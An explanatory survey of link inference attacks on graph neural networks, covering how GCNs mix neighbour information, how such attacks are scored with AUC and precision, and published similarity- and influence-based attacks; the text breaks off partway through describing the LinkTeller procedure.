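# Link inference attacks on graph neural networks, and why protecting only the predictions leaves node embeddings exposed

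## Graph neural networks, private links and how an attack is scored

In a link inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether two nodes of a private graph are connected, using the outputs of a machine learning model trained on that graph or anything else the model's owner releases. The graph may record friendships, payments or chemical interactions. The model is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of its neighbours. Companies use GNNs to recommend products and detect fraud. Because a node's result depends on its neighbours, it contains some information about who they are. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) described the first attacks that recover links from a GNN's published class probabilities. Some defences blur only those probabilities and leave the internal vectors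 behind them unchanged, so an attacker who obtains the vectors can use them instead.

### From a friendship to a prediction

In a social network, each person is a node and each friendship is a link. The adjacency matrix, A, records the links in a table with one row and one column per person. If Ana is friends with Ben, and Ben with Cal, but Ana and Cal have never met, the table looks like this:

| | Ana | Ben | Cal |
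|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A second table, X, holds the node features, with one row per person and entries for age, interests or the words in a profile. Suppose the network's owner wants to find fake accounts and already knows which of a few hundred accounts are fake. The task is node classification, which means predicting the class of every other node from A, X and the known labels.

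The most widely studied GNN for this task is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. It works in rounds, or layers, and each layer applies the same rule:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

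- $H^{(l)}$ is the table of node vectors at the start of the round. In the first round it is simply X.
- $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trainable weights, the same for every node, that turns each vector into a new one.
- $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with ones added along the diagonal. Multiplying by it replaces each person's vector with the sum of their own vector and their friends' vectors.
- $\tilde{D}$ counts each person's links, plus one for the added self-connection. The two factors of $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ scale the sum, so that whatever passes between persons i and j has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where d is that count. Without the scaling, people with many friends would end up with huge vectors.
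- $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

Suppose the only feature is "plays chess", which is 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben and Cal, and we ignore the weights. Including self-connections, Ana has 2 connections, Ben has 3 and Cal has 2. After one round, Ben's value is $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41, although he does not play chess, and Cal's is still 0. After a second round, Cal's value is about 0.17, all of which came through Ben. If Ana and Ben were not friends, Ben's and Cal's values would stay at 0 however many rounds the network ran. One friendship therefore changes the numbers of both people it joins and of others nearby, and link inference exploits these changes.

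After the last round, each node has a vector called its embedding, and the table of all embeddings is called H. A classifier head then turns each embedding into a posterior, the list of probabilities that the node belongs to each class. In *Beyond Homophily*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a typical model of this kind on Cora, a standard test graph of documents joined by citations. The model turns each document's 1,433 features into a vector of 16 numbers, puts that vector through a second round of mixing, and outputs seven probabilities, one per class. Its classifier head does no further mixing between neighbours, so a document's posterior depends on the rest of the graph only through its embedding. In the original two-layer design of Kipf and Welling, the second round of mixing and the classification are one step, so the embedding is the output of the first round, and the model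 still computes the posteriors from the embeddings.

Training adjusts the weights until the model gives high probability to the right class for the labelled nodes. It needs few labels. Kipf and Welling used 20 per class on their citation graphs, along with the features of every node and all the links.

### What the attacker can query and see

In the transductive setting, every node the model will ever classify is already in the graph during training, even if its label is missing. To get a prediction, a user sends only the node's identifier. The model computes the prediction from the node's full neighbourhood, which includes any link the attacker wants to know about.

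In the inductive setting, the trained model also handles new nodes or entirely new graphs, and setups differ in who supplies the links at query time. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the user supplies them. To query a node, the attacker has to send its features along with whatever part of its neighbourhood the attacker knows. The query cannot include the link the attacker is trying to infer. An attacker who knows no links sends the node connected only to itself, and the private graph can then affect the answer only through the trained weights.

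Wu, Long and colleagues (2021), in *LINKTELLER*, consider the other case, where the server holds the links. In their example, one subdivision of an international internet company has data on how users interact, another has data on what users do, and privacy rules forbid the first from copying its data to the second. So the second subdivision sends its users' features to the first, which runs the GNN on its private links and returns predictions. Every prediction depends on link data that never leave the first subdivision.

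Both papers assume black-box access, where the attacker can only query the model and read its posteriors. As an example of how an attacker could get this access, He and colleagues describe a social network that uses an outside firm's tool to detect fake accounts and sends the predictions back to the firm for debugging. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's trained parameters.

An owner can publish a GNN's weights without publishing the graph, because in the rule above the size of $W^{(l)}$ depends only on the lengths of the vectors, and A is a separate input. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the parameters but not the graph, and who reruns the model on guessed graphs to find one that reproduces the outputs. He and colleagues remark that white-box access already reveals the graph, because the architecture of a GNN often follows the graph's structure. That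 is right if the owner hands over the model and the graph together, but it does not follow for the weights alone.

Access to embeddings falls between black-box and white-box access. Zhou and colleagues point out that a company may pass embeddings to another team for search, recommendation or debugging, and it can do so without releasing any parameters.

### The question an attack answers

In link inference, an attacker uses what they can see to decide whether two nodes, u and v, are connected in the private graph. *Subgraph Federated Learning via Spectral Methods* (2025), which deals with organisations that train a model jointly without pooling their graphs, states this as a statistical test between two hypotheses, $A_{uv} = 0$ (no link) and $A_{uv} = 1$ (a link). In practice, the attacker computes a score for the pair and infers a link if the score passes a threshold. Repeating this for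 every pair produces a reconstruction of the whole graph. The attacker's background knowledge also matters a good deal, and He and colleagues distinguish eight kinds. This description assumes a graph with one type of node and one type of link; link inference is more complicated on heterogeneous graphs, which have several.

Link inference resembles two older problems. Link prediction, the task behind "people you may know", also guesses whether two nodes are connected, but it uses their features or links already known, for example by counting shared friends, and doesn't depend on a trained model leaking anything. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record, here a node, was in the training data. In the transductive setting, a link inference attacker often already knows this, since everyone on the network is in the graph. Knowing that Ana and Ben are both in the graph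 does not reveal whether they are friends.

Link prediction works because connected nodes tend to resemble each other. Their tendency to share a class is called homophily, and the opposite, where links mostly join different classes, is called heterophily. Zhou and colleagues measure homophily as the share of links that join nodes of the same class, which is 81% on Cora and 13% on Texas, a graph of 183 web pages.

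Homophily makes a successful attack hard to interpret. Two chess players with similar profiles are more likely than average to be friends, and almost any classifier will give them similar predictions, even one that never had access to the friendship graph. An attacker who guesses "friends" because the predictions are similar will often be right, though the private graph may have contributed nothing. To claim that the model leaks links, one has to show that its outputs reveal more about them than the features already do.

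### AUC, and the comparison with features alone

Researchers usually measure how well a score separates connected from unconnected pairs by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of links an attack detects against the share of unconnected pairs it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen connected pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unconnected pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

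Wu, He and colleagues tested attacks that used features alone, posteriors alone, or both on six inductive models. The posteriors here come from the weakest kind of query, in which the attacker sends each node without any neighbours. Cora (a slightly larger version), Pubmed and DBLP are citation graphs, Photo and Computers link Amazon products that people buy together, and LastFM links users who follow each other. The last column is the difference between using both and using features alone.

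| Graph | Features alone | Posteriors alone | Both | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.748 | 0.859 | 0.876 | 0.128 |
| Pubmed | 0.876 | 0.768 | 0.889 | 0.013 |
| DBLP | 0.692 | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.142 |
| Photo | 0.813 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.079 |
| Computers | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.869 | 0.048 |
| LastFM | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.883 | 0.085 |

On Pubmed, the features alone give an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.768 from posteriors. An attacker who already has the features gains almost nothing from the model. On DBLP and Cora the gain is substantial, though some of it may reflect knowledge of the classes more than of particular links. With these queries, the graph affects the model's output only through the weights, and a model that has learned to recognise classes helps an attacker wherever most links connect nodes of the same class.

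The comparison assumes that the attacker has the features. This is true for the company with two subdivisions, because the attacker supplies them. For someone who sees only the predictions, whatever the posteriors reveal about links is new information.

The result also depends on how the attacker computes the score. Zhou and colleagues scored pairs on Cora without training an attack model, by taking the dot product of the two nodes' vectors. Features gave an AUC of 0.781, embeddings 0.766 and predictions 0.712. Wu, He and colleagues instead found that posteriors did much better than features on their version of the same graph, but they used a trained classifier, attacked a different kind of GNN and worked in an inductive setting. He and colleagues, who measured the distance between two nodes' vectors, found that posteriors did better than features on two of three citation graphs and worse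 on all five chemical ones. I would therefore not read much into a single ranking of features against outputs, and a low AUC from one simple score does not limit what a better attack could extract.

### Scores below one half

On Texas, the same simple score applied to the model's predictions gives an AUC of 0.27, far worse than guessing. The predictions still leak information about links, because the score tends to rank connected pairs below unconnected ones and an attacker can reverse the ranking. Reversing it changes an AUC of a into 1 − a, so 0.27 becomes 0.73. Features on the same graph give 0.561, so the predictions reveal more about links than the features do. The likely reason for the low original AUC is heterophily. When links mostly join pages of different classes, dissimilar predictions are a sign of a link.

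However, the attacker has to know that the score needs reversing. A few known links would be enough to find out, and general knowledge about how such pages link to each other might be too. An evaluator must not use the test answers to choose the better direction, because that lifts every result to at least 0.5, even for pure noise. Fatima, Limnios and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators*, which covers a related setting where the attacker examines artificial graphs made from a private one. They choose the score's direction and threshold on validation data, freeze both, and test once on held-out data.

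A defence that lowers an attack's AUC from 0.9 to 0.5 has stopped that attack, because the attack now does no better than guessing. Lowering the AUC to 0.2 leaves the links exposed, since an attacker who realises the scores are reversed can flip them and get an AUC of 0.8.

### Few pairs are links

AUC leaves out something that matters to anyone who acts on an attack's answers, namely how rare links are. Cora has 2,708 nodes, which makes 2,708 × 2,707 / 2 = 3,665,278 pairs. By the count of Zhou and colleagues, 5,278 of them are links, or about one pair in 700. (Published versions of Cora differ slightly; Kipf and Welling list 5,429 links, which changes nothing below.)

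Suppose an attack catches 90% of the links and raises a false alarm on only 10% of the unconnected pairs. Run on the whole graph, it gives:

- 0.9 × 5,278, or about 4,750 links correctly flagged
- 0.1 × 3,660,000 = 366,000 unconnected pairs wrongly flagged

About 1.3% of the roughly 370,750 pairs the attack flags are links. That is nine times the rate among pairs picked at random, but almost 99% of the flagged pairs are still false positives.

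Most published tests use far fewer unconnected pairs. He and colleagues take all the links in a graph and add an equal number of randomly chosen unconnected pairs, following common practice in link prediction. Wu, He and colleagues do the same, and so does *LinkThief* (2024), a later attack that combines the similarity of two nodes with knowledge about the structure around them. On Cora, such a test would include 5,278 unconnected pairs, and our imaginary attack would wrongly flag about 528 of them. Nine in ten of the pairs it flagged would be linked, but only because the test gave it fewer unconnected pairs to reject.

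An attack's precision can be far higher in a balanced test than over all the pairs in a graph. He and colleagues attacked Citeseer, another citation graph, using a clustering algorithm to choose the threshold without labelled pairs. In the balanced test, 79% of the pairs the attack flagged were links (a precision of 0.788), and it found 99% of the links (a recall of 0.991). It therefore also flagged about 27% of the unconnected pairs. Citeseer has 3,327 nodes and so about 5.5 million pairs. At the same threshold, the attack would flag almost 1.5 million of them to find some 4,600 links, and its precision would fall to about 0.3%.

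AUC is the same whether or not the test is balanced, because it always compares one connected pair with one unconnected pair. *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* (2025), a study of one defence, gives this as a reason to prefer AUC to precision and recall. It is a good reason when comparing attacks across graphs of different density, but it also means that a high AUC does not show whether an attack would be usable. For example, the imaginary attack on Cora, which gives only a yes or no for each pair, has an AUC of exactly 0.90.

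Wu, Long and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the rarity of connected pairs. Those are the pairs that matter, so they report precision and recall, along with AUC for comparison with earlier work. They note that the precision of random guessing equals the density of the graph, which gives a natural baseline. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) compares a whole recovered graph with the real one. On Cora, without any defence, two of its attacks reach F1-scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 42% and 38%, and a third recovers every link without error.

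The rarity of links does not by itself keep them private. In a test on 500 users drawn from a Russian graph of the streaming site Twitch, with the real proportion of links, the attack by Wu, Long and colleagues had a precision of 72% and a recall of 79% when the attacker had a correct estimate of the density. But when links are rare, an attack needs a very low false alarm rate to be precise. On Cora, an attack that catches 90% of links can wrongly flag only about 0.13% of unconnected pairs if half the pairs it flags are to be real links. Many attacks with a high AUC have a far higher false alarm rate than that.

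The balanced test is closer to the truth in the worrying case where an attacker already suspects a particular pair, rather than searching the whole graph. A "yes" from an attack with 90% detection and 10% false alarms multiplies the odds of a link by nine, whatever the odds were before. For a random pair on Cora, the odds rise from about 1:693 to 1:77. For an investigator who thought there was a one in ten chance that two people knew each other, they rise to even.

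## Inferring links from similar predictions

The simplest link inference attacks, called similarity-based attacks, compare the posteriors of two nodes and infer a link if the posteriors are close. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* contrasts them with influence-based attacks, which measure how strongly one node affects another.

Connected nodes tend to get similar posteriors partly because a GNN mixes their vectors. Suppose a feature is 1 for one user and 0 for another, and neither has any other friends. If they are not friends, a round of a GCN leaves these values at 1 and 0. If they are friends, both values become 0.5, and the feature no longer distinguishes them. The effect is weaker for people with many friends, because each friend is only one term in a long sum. Having friends in common also makes the two vectors more similar.

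Linked nodes also tend to share a class (homophily), and training pushes the posteriors of all nodes in a class towards the same answer, whether or not they are linked. The similarity between two posteriors may therefore come from a link, a shared class, or both.

### A distance and a threshold

Suppose a model sorts users into three groups by their main interest (sport, music or games) and returns these invented posteriors:

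- Ana: 0.70, 0.20, 0.10
- Ben: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10
- Cal: 0.10, 0.20, 0.70

As before, Ana and Ben are friends, and so are Ben and Cal. The Euclidean distance between two posteriors is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, so for Ana and Ben it is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²), or about 0.14. The correlation distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two posteriors after each one's mean is subtracted from its entries.

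| Pair | Friends? | Euclidean distance | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | yes | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Ben and Cal | yes | 0.79 | 1.89 |
| Ana and Cal | no | 0.85 | 1.74 |

An attacker who infers a link whenever the Euclidean distance is below 0.5 finds the friendship between Ana and Ben but misses the one between Ben and Cal. A threshold of 0.8 would classify all three pairs correctly, but the attacker can't tell from the posteriors that 0.8 is the right choice. The AUC is still 1, because both pairs of friends are closer than Ana and Cal, who have never met. With the correlation distance, Ana and Cal are closer than Ben and Cal, and the AUC falls to 0.5.

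He and colleagues ran this attack on real graphs with eight distances: cosine, Euclidean, squared Euclidean, correlation, Chebyshev, Bray-Curtis, Manhattan and Canberra. Correlation distance worked best, followed by cosine, and Canberra worked worst, unlike in the invented example. On Citeseer, the AUCs for these three distances were 0.959, 0.946 and 0.801.

Results also varied a lot between graphs. With the correlation distance, the AUC was 0.929 on Cora and 0.874 on Pubmed, but only about 0.63 on ENZYMES, a chemical graph. Choosing a threshold by clustering worked reasonably well on Citeseer, but on ENZYMES it flagged almost every pair as linked. It found every link, but only 50.1% of the flagged pairs were links, in a test where half of all pairs were.

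### What background knowledge adds

An attacker may know more than the posteriors. He and colleagues consider three kinds of background knowledge:

- the node features, along with the class labels of a few nodes
- part of the private graph, meaning some of its links
- a shadow dataset, which is another graph, with its own features and labels, that the attacker can use for practice

The attacker either has or lacks each of these, which gives eight possible attacks. He and colleagues tested them on three citation graphs and five chemical graphs, with a two-layer GCN trained on the labels of 10% of the nodes. They split a balanced set of connected and unconnected node pairs in half, using one half as the attacker's prior knowledge of the graph and the other for testing. The table gives the AUCs for Citeseer and for AIDS, one of the chemical graphs. For attacks with a shadow dataset, it shows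 the result with whichever of the other seven graphs worked best as that dataset. He and colleagues give the AIDS result for attack 2 only in a chart.

| Attack | Node features | Part of the graph | Shadow dataset | Citeseer | AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | 0.959 | 0.691 |
| 1 | no | no | yes | 0.965 | 0.730 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | 0.878 | – |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 0.973 | 0.961 |
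| 4 | no | yes | yes | 0.967 | 0.763 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | 0.969 | 0.875 |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | 0.977 | 0.925 |

On Citeseer, He et al. compare a score of 0.878 for an attacker with only the node features to 0.977 for one with all three kinds of background knowledge. This comparison overstates the value of background knowledge. The 0.878 apparently comes from comparing the features themselves, since an attacker who ignores them and compares posteriors already gets 0.959. Background knowledge helps much more on AIDS, where posteriors alone predict links poorly.

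Attack 2 has no known links to learn from, so it still relies on a single distance. The attacker can measure it between the two nodes' features or between their posteriors. He and colleagues also tried a reference model, which is an ordinary neural network that the attacker trains on the features without any graph. If f(u) is node u's posterior from the GNN and g(u) is its posterior from the reference model, the attacker computes

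$$d(f(u), f(v)) - d(g(u), g(v))$$

A strongly negative result means that the GNN makes the two nodes more alike than expected from their features. This score comes closest to isolating what the private graph contributes, but it was not the best choice on any of the eight datasets. This makes sense because subtracting the similarity that comes from features discards some evidence of a link that an attacker would want to use.

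An attacker who knows part of the graph can instead train a classifier on the known links. In attack 3, the classifier's inputs are all eight distances and two sets of numbers, one computed from the two posteriors class by class and the other from their entropies. The entropy of a posterior, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is low when most of the probability is on one class and high when it is spread across several. It is 0.80 for Ana and 0.90 for Ben. The attacker combines the two nodes' values by taking their average, product, absolute difference and squared difference, so that the order of the nodes doesn't matter. Attack 6 adds the same measurements from a reference model and from the node features.

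### Practising on another graph

An attacker with a shadow dataset but no known links can train a classifier on the shadow graph and apply it to the target. But the shadow and target models may have different numbers of classes. Cora has seven classes and Citeseer has six, so a classifier that takes two lists of seven probabilities cannot use Citeseer's posteriors.

The solution in attack 1 is to use only measurements whose number does not depend on the number of classes. The attacker:

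1. trains a GNN on the shadow graph
2. takes all its connected pairs and an equal number of unconnected pairs, and computes twelve numbers for each pair, namely the eight distances and the four combinations of the two entropies
3. trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart
4. queries the target model, computes the same twelve numbers for a pair of its nodes, and runs the classifier on them

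To use a shadow dataset, the attacker has to give up the class-by-class comparison of posteriors, which He and colleagues found to be the most useful input in attack 3. They say this is why attacks 4 and 7 do worse than attacks 3 and 6, even though the attacker knows more. An attacker who already has part of the graph would do better to ignore the shadow dataset.

Transfer usually works best within a field. Attack 1 reaches an AUC of 0.965 on Citeseer with Cora as the shadow dataset, but only 0.801 with AIDS. Node features seem to transfer particularly badly. When the target is Cora and the shadow dataset is DHFR, a chemical graph, attack 1 reaches 0.811. Attack 5, which adds the features, reaches only 0.568, far below the 0.929 that an attacker gets on Cora with no background knowledge. The best-case results in the table assume that the attacker picks the right shadow dataset, which is hard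 without already knowing the target graph's links.

Knowing part of the graph helped the attacker most, followed by node features and then the shadow dataset. Attack 3 had an AUC above 0.93 on every graph except ENZYMES, where its AUC was 0.882. These tests made the strong assumption that the attacker already knew half of the private graph's links, but He et al. varied the share and saw no strong effect. *GRID* (2025), which proposes a defence, likewise treats attack 6 as the strongest of the attacks that use partial knowledge of the target.

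He and colleagues also compared their attacks with ordinary link prediction based on the known part of the graph. Most of the attacks did better, and all eight did on the chemical graph COX2. This supports the view that GNNs add to the risk, although the attacks that use node features use information that the link predictor doesn't have.

### Attacks on models that accept new nodes

Wu, He and colleagues extended similarity-based attacks to the inductive setting, where the attacker supplies each node's neighbourhood. Their posterior-only attacks use only the model's predictions, while their combined attacks add node features, measures of how much two neighbourhoods overlap, or both. They consider queries that include no neighbours, direct neighbours, or neighbours up to two steps away.

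Wu, He and colleagues split each of their six graphs in half and discarded the links between the halves. They used one half as the target model's data and the other as the shadow dataset. The attacker therefore practises on data very similar to the target's, but knows none of the target's links unless the attack requires them.

Adding posteriors to the features improved the attack on every graph, even when the attacker knew no links. The last two columns of the next table cover an attacker who knows the features and the surrounding links. They compare the best attack that ignores the model with the best attack that uses it.

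| Graph | Posteriors, no neighbours | Posteriors, direct neighbours | Best without the model | Best with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.859 | 0.849 | 0.820 | 0.909 |
| Pubmed | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.889 | 0.939 |
| DBLP | 0.781 | 0.821 | 0.804 | 0.929 |
| Photo | 0.877 | 0.898 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Computers | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| LastFM | 0.850 | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.930 |

Sending the direct neighbours helps a little on five graphs and hurts slightly on Cora. Adding neighbours two steps away changes almost nothing. Using the model improves on the best attack without it by 0.065 on average. The gain is small on the two Amazon graphs, Photo and Computers, because an attacker can already guess most links from how much two nodes' neighbourhoods overlap.

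The average may obscure how well attacks work on the links that matter most. Wu, He and colleagues sorted the links in each graph by how similar the two nodes' features are and by how much their neighbourhoods overlap. Attacks that don't use the model got much worse for dissimilar pairs, while posterior-only attacks stayed fairly stable. The researchers call a link "surprising" if the posteriors reveal it and the conventional method misses it, and such links were especially common among pairs with dissimilar features. They suspect that the model memorises these links in training. Some of this pattern is built into the comparison, because a method that looks for similar features will miss links between dissimilar nodes, and any other working method will find some of those. Still, the posteriors do help reveal friendships between people with nothing obvious in common, which an outsider could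 not have guessed.

These attacks depended less on the choice of shadow dataset than He and colleagues' attacks did. The attack with direct neighbours had an AUC between 0.847 and 0.867 on Cora and between 0.737 and 0.814 on Pubmed, whichever of the six graphs the attacker practised on. Wu, He and colleagues conclude that the attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture either. That seems too strong for dense graphs, because on Photo the AUC of the attack without neighbours fell from 0.877 to 0.722 when the attacker practised on a different kind of GNN.

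### Pairs within a class and pairs across classes

The attacks above apply one rule to every pair of nodes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* that this hides large differences in risk. They separate pairs that share a predicted class from pairs that don't, which any attacker can do from the posteriors.

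Their theory starts from the similarity score, which is one minus the distance. They assume that the scores of connected and of unconnected pairs each follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attack has a false alarm rate α and detects a share β of the links, then

$$V = z_{1-\alpha} + z_{\beta} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}$$

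where $z_p$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. V measures how far apart the two distributions are, in standard deviations, and doesn't depend on the threshold. When V is 0, the attacker can only guess. A V of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76.

Zhang and colleagues then calculate how much one extra link changes the distance between two nodes. They use a single round of mixing, in which each node's value becomes the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. Suppose the typical value is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and every node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other class.

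- Two nodes in class 0 both have an average of 1/5. If they become friends, both averages change to 1/6. The distance between them is zero before and after.
- A node in class 0 has an average of 0.2 and a node in class 1 has 0.8, a distance of 0.6. If they become friends, the averages become 0.33 and 0.67, and the distance falls to 0.33.

A link between two nodes of different classes gives each node a neighbour unlike its own class and pulls the two towards each other, while a link within a class only adds a similar neighbour. This pull is proportional to the gap between the classes, so a model that separates the classes better should also leak more about the links between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between accuracy and link privacy.

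The calculation follows class averages only. Two friends in the same class also mix their individual features, and this makes them more alike in ways that the averages don't capture, so the real leakage within a class is not zero. Zhang and colleagues measured it on ten datasets. These are some of the AUCs for a GCN with the cosine distance:

| Graph | Same predicted class | Different predicted classes |
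|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.697 | 0.926 |
| Citeseer | 0.738 | 0.934 |
| Pubmed | 0.777 | 0.932 |
| Proteins | 0.501 | 0.965 |
| COX2 | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| Credit | 0.776 | 0.532 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.905 | 0.821 |

Links between classes and links within a class are clearly not equally easy to detect, but which kind is easier varies by dataset. Links between classes were easier to detect on seven of the ten datasets, as the theory would suggest. The opposite was true on COX2, ogbn-arxiv (a large citation graph), and Credit, which connects people with similar spending patterns.

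### How shared class inflates the overall AUC

An attack on Cora that infers links only from whether two documents share a class would detect 81% of the links, because 81% of Cora's links join documents of the same class (its homophily). If the seven classes were equal in size, the attack would also wrongly flag one in seven unconnected pairs, giving an AUC of about 0.83. The actual AUC would be slightly lower because the classes are unequal. The attack would score this well even though it cannot tell linked pairs from unlinked ones within a class.

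The published figures show the same effect. With the correlation distance, He and colleagues found an overall AUC of 0.929 on Cora. Zhang and colleagues, who trained their own models, used the same distance and found 0.695 within classes and 0.909 across them. The overall AUC can be higher than both because most connected pairs share a class and most unconnected pairs do not, so pooling the groups credits the attack for distinguishing same-class pairs from different-class pairs. For an attacker who wants to know which of two papers on the same subject a third one cites, 0.695 is the more relevant number. This explanation also fits the finding that the posterior-only attacks of Wu, He and colleagues performed nearly as well when the model returned only the predicted class.

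Canberra distance was the worst of the eight distances overall, but within classes on Cora it had an AUC of 0.823, compared with 0.697 for cosine. It was also the best within classes on Citeseer and Pubmed. Canberra divides each difference by the sum of the two probabilities, so it gives weight to the small probabilities that a model assigns to unlikely classes. Those probably carry most of the information that distinguishes one pair of same-class nodes from another. On ogbn-arxiv, however, Canberra did barely better than guessing within classes.

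Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack that uses a different threshold for each group. Pairs within a class keep the ordinary threshold τ, which the attacker finds by clustering. If r is the share of all pairs that cross classes, the threshold for those pairs is

$$\tau_{\text{cross}} = r\,\tau + (1 - r)$$

This threshold is always at least as high as τ, so the attacker requires more similarity to infer a link between nodes in different classes. On COX2, with the Euclidean distance, the threshold rises from 0.73 to 0.91.

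Zhang and colleagues measured the attack's accuracy as the share of pairs, connected or not, that it classifies correctly. For cross-class pairs and the cosine distance, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 98.2% on Proteins and from 52.4% to 88.5% on DHFR, but fell slightly on Cora (from 90.0% to 88.2%) and Citeseer (from 92.2% to 91.3%).

The gain on Proteins is much smaller over all pairs, where success rose only from 51.1% to 51.4%. This implies that fewer than 1% of the tested pairs crossed classes. If r is that small, the new threshold is above 0.99, and the attack predicts "no link" for nearly every cross-class pair. Raising a threshold can remove false alarms, but it cannot reveal links that the old one missed. Zhang and colleagues reply that the absence of a link can be confidential too, and fewer false alarms do make an attack more precise. But their experiment doesn't show that an attacker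 who treats the groups separately would discover more friendships.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has examined more closely what a similarity score detects. *Graph in the Vault* (2025) describes a system that keeps the private graph inside secure hardware. To test the system, the paper compares the attack's AUC with that of the same attack on a network trained only on node features, rather than with the chance level of 0.5.

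Zhou and colleagues find that leakage depends on the combination of homophily and the model's design. Zhang and colleagues' results on Cora are consistent with this, with a cross-class AUC of 0.926 for a GCN but 0.696 for GraphSAGE, another type of GNN. When Zhou and colleagues averaged similarity scores from sources such as features, embeddings and predictions, the attack often improved little and sometimes got worse, because the scores repeat much of the same information and have different scales. The trained classifiers of He and colleagues did benefit from combining inputs, presumably because they could learn how to weight each one.

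D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether similarity reveals the link itself in *Lethe*, a benchmark for edge unlearning. Edge unlearning aims to make a trained model forget particular links, for example because a user has asked for their deletion. As a reference, they removed 5% of the links from each graph and retrained the model from scratch. They then ran a posterior-similarity attack on both the original and the retrained GCN to measure how well it distinguished the deleted links from pairs that had never been connected.

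| Graph | Trained with the links | Retrained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.639 | 0.635 |
| Computers | 0.525 | 0.587 |
| DBLP | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Flickr | 0.746 | 0.765 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The attack did about as well against a model that had never seen the links, and on Computers and Flickr it did better. In these tests, the score reflected how similar two nodes or their surroundings were, and hardly depended on whether the model had trained on the link between them.

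D'Angelo and colleagues, however, chose a hard case for the attacker by deleting the links with the most other paths around them. A single link has the least influence there because the surrounding links carry much of the same information. A link in a sparse part of the graph could leave a clearer trace. The retrained model also still had all the other links of the two nodes, including those to friends they share, so the results don't mean that node features alone explain the similarity. Even if the owner deletes a link to keep a friendship secret and retrains the whole model, an attacker who compares posteriors can guess the link about as well as before.

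## Inferring links from how predictions react

An attacker who can change the model's inputs can infer links even between nodes that are not similar. The attacker slightly alters one node's features, runs the model again and checks which other nodes' predictions change. As long as the trained weights stay fixed, a GNN carries a change in one node's features to other nodes only along links, so if another node's prediction changes, some path connects the two.

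### A small change in a chain of friends

Suppose Cal is also friends with Dan, so the friendships form a chain from Ana to Ben to Cal to Dan. As before, the only feature is "plays chess", which is 1 for Ana and 0 for everyone else, and we ignore the trained weights. The attacker raises Ana's value from 1 to 1.1 and divides the change in each person's output by 0.1.

| Layers in the network | Ben (1 step away) | Cal (2 steps) | Dan (3 steps) |
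|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

With one layer, only Ben's prediction changes, because he is Ana's only direct neighbour. With two layers, Cal's changes too, by about 40% as much as Ben's. Wu, Long and colleagues prove that in a GCN with k layers, nodes more than k steps apart have no influence on each other. Against a one-layer GCN, any change therefore means a link. Against a two-layer GCN, the attacker can rule out every pair more than two steps apart, but still has to tell friends from friends of friends.

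Friends usually react more strongly, but not always. If Ana's only friend were a celebrity with 98 other friends, the same two-layer calculation would give the celebrity a reaction of about 0.04, well below Cal's 0.14.

Ana and Ben differ on the only feature in this example, and the attack still finds their friendship. Unlike a similarity attack, it does not need their posteriors to be alike, only that the model passes something along the link. The reaction also depends on the link itself. If the owner deletes the friendship between Ana and Ben from the graph, Ben stops reacting to Ana however many layers the network has. D'Angelo and colleagues found that a similarity attack guessed deleted links about as well as before. (If Ana and Ben had a friend in common, a weaker reaction would remain in networks of two or more layers.)

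### LinkTeller

Wu, Long and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called LinkTeller. The setting is the company with two subdivisions, here Alice, who holds the links and runs the GNN, and Bob, the attacker, who holds the features. Bob also supplies the features and labels for training, and can then request predictions for any set of nodes. He knows neither the architecture nor the parameters of the model, and he has no known links and no shadow dataset. He proceeds as follows:

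1. He sends the features of all n nodes he is interested in and records the predictions, P.
2. He multiplies the features of one node, v, by 1 + Δ, where Δ is small, leaves the rest alone, and records the new predictions, P′.
3. For every other node u, he computes the influence of v on u, which is the length of the change in u's prediction relative to the size of the edit:

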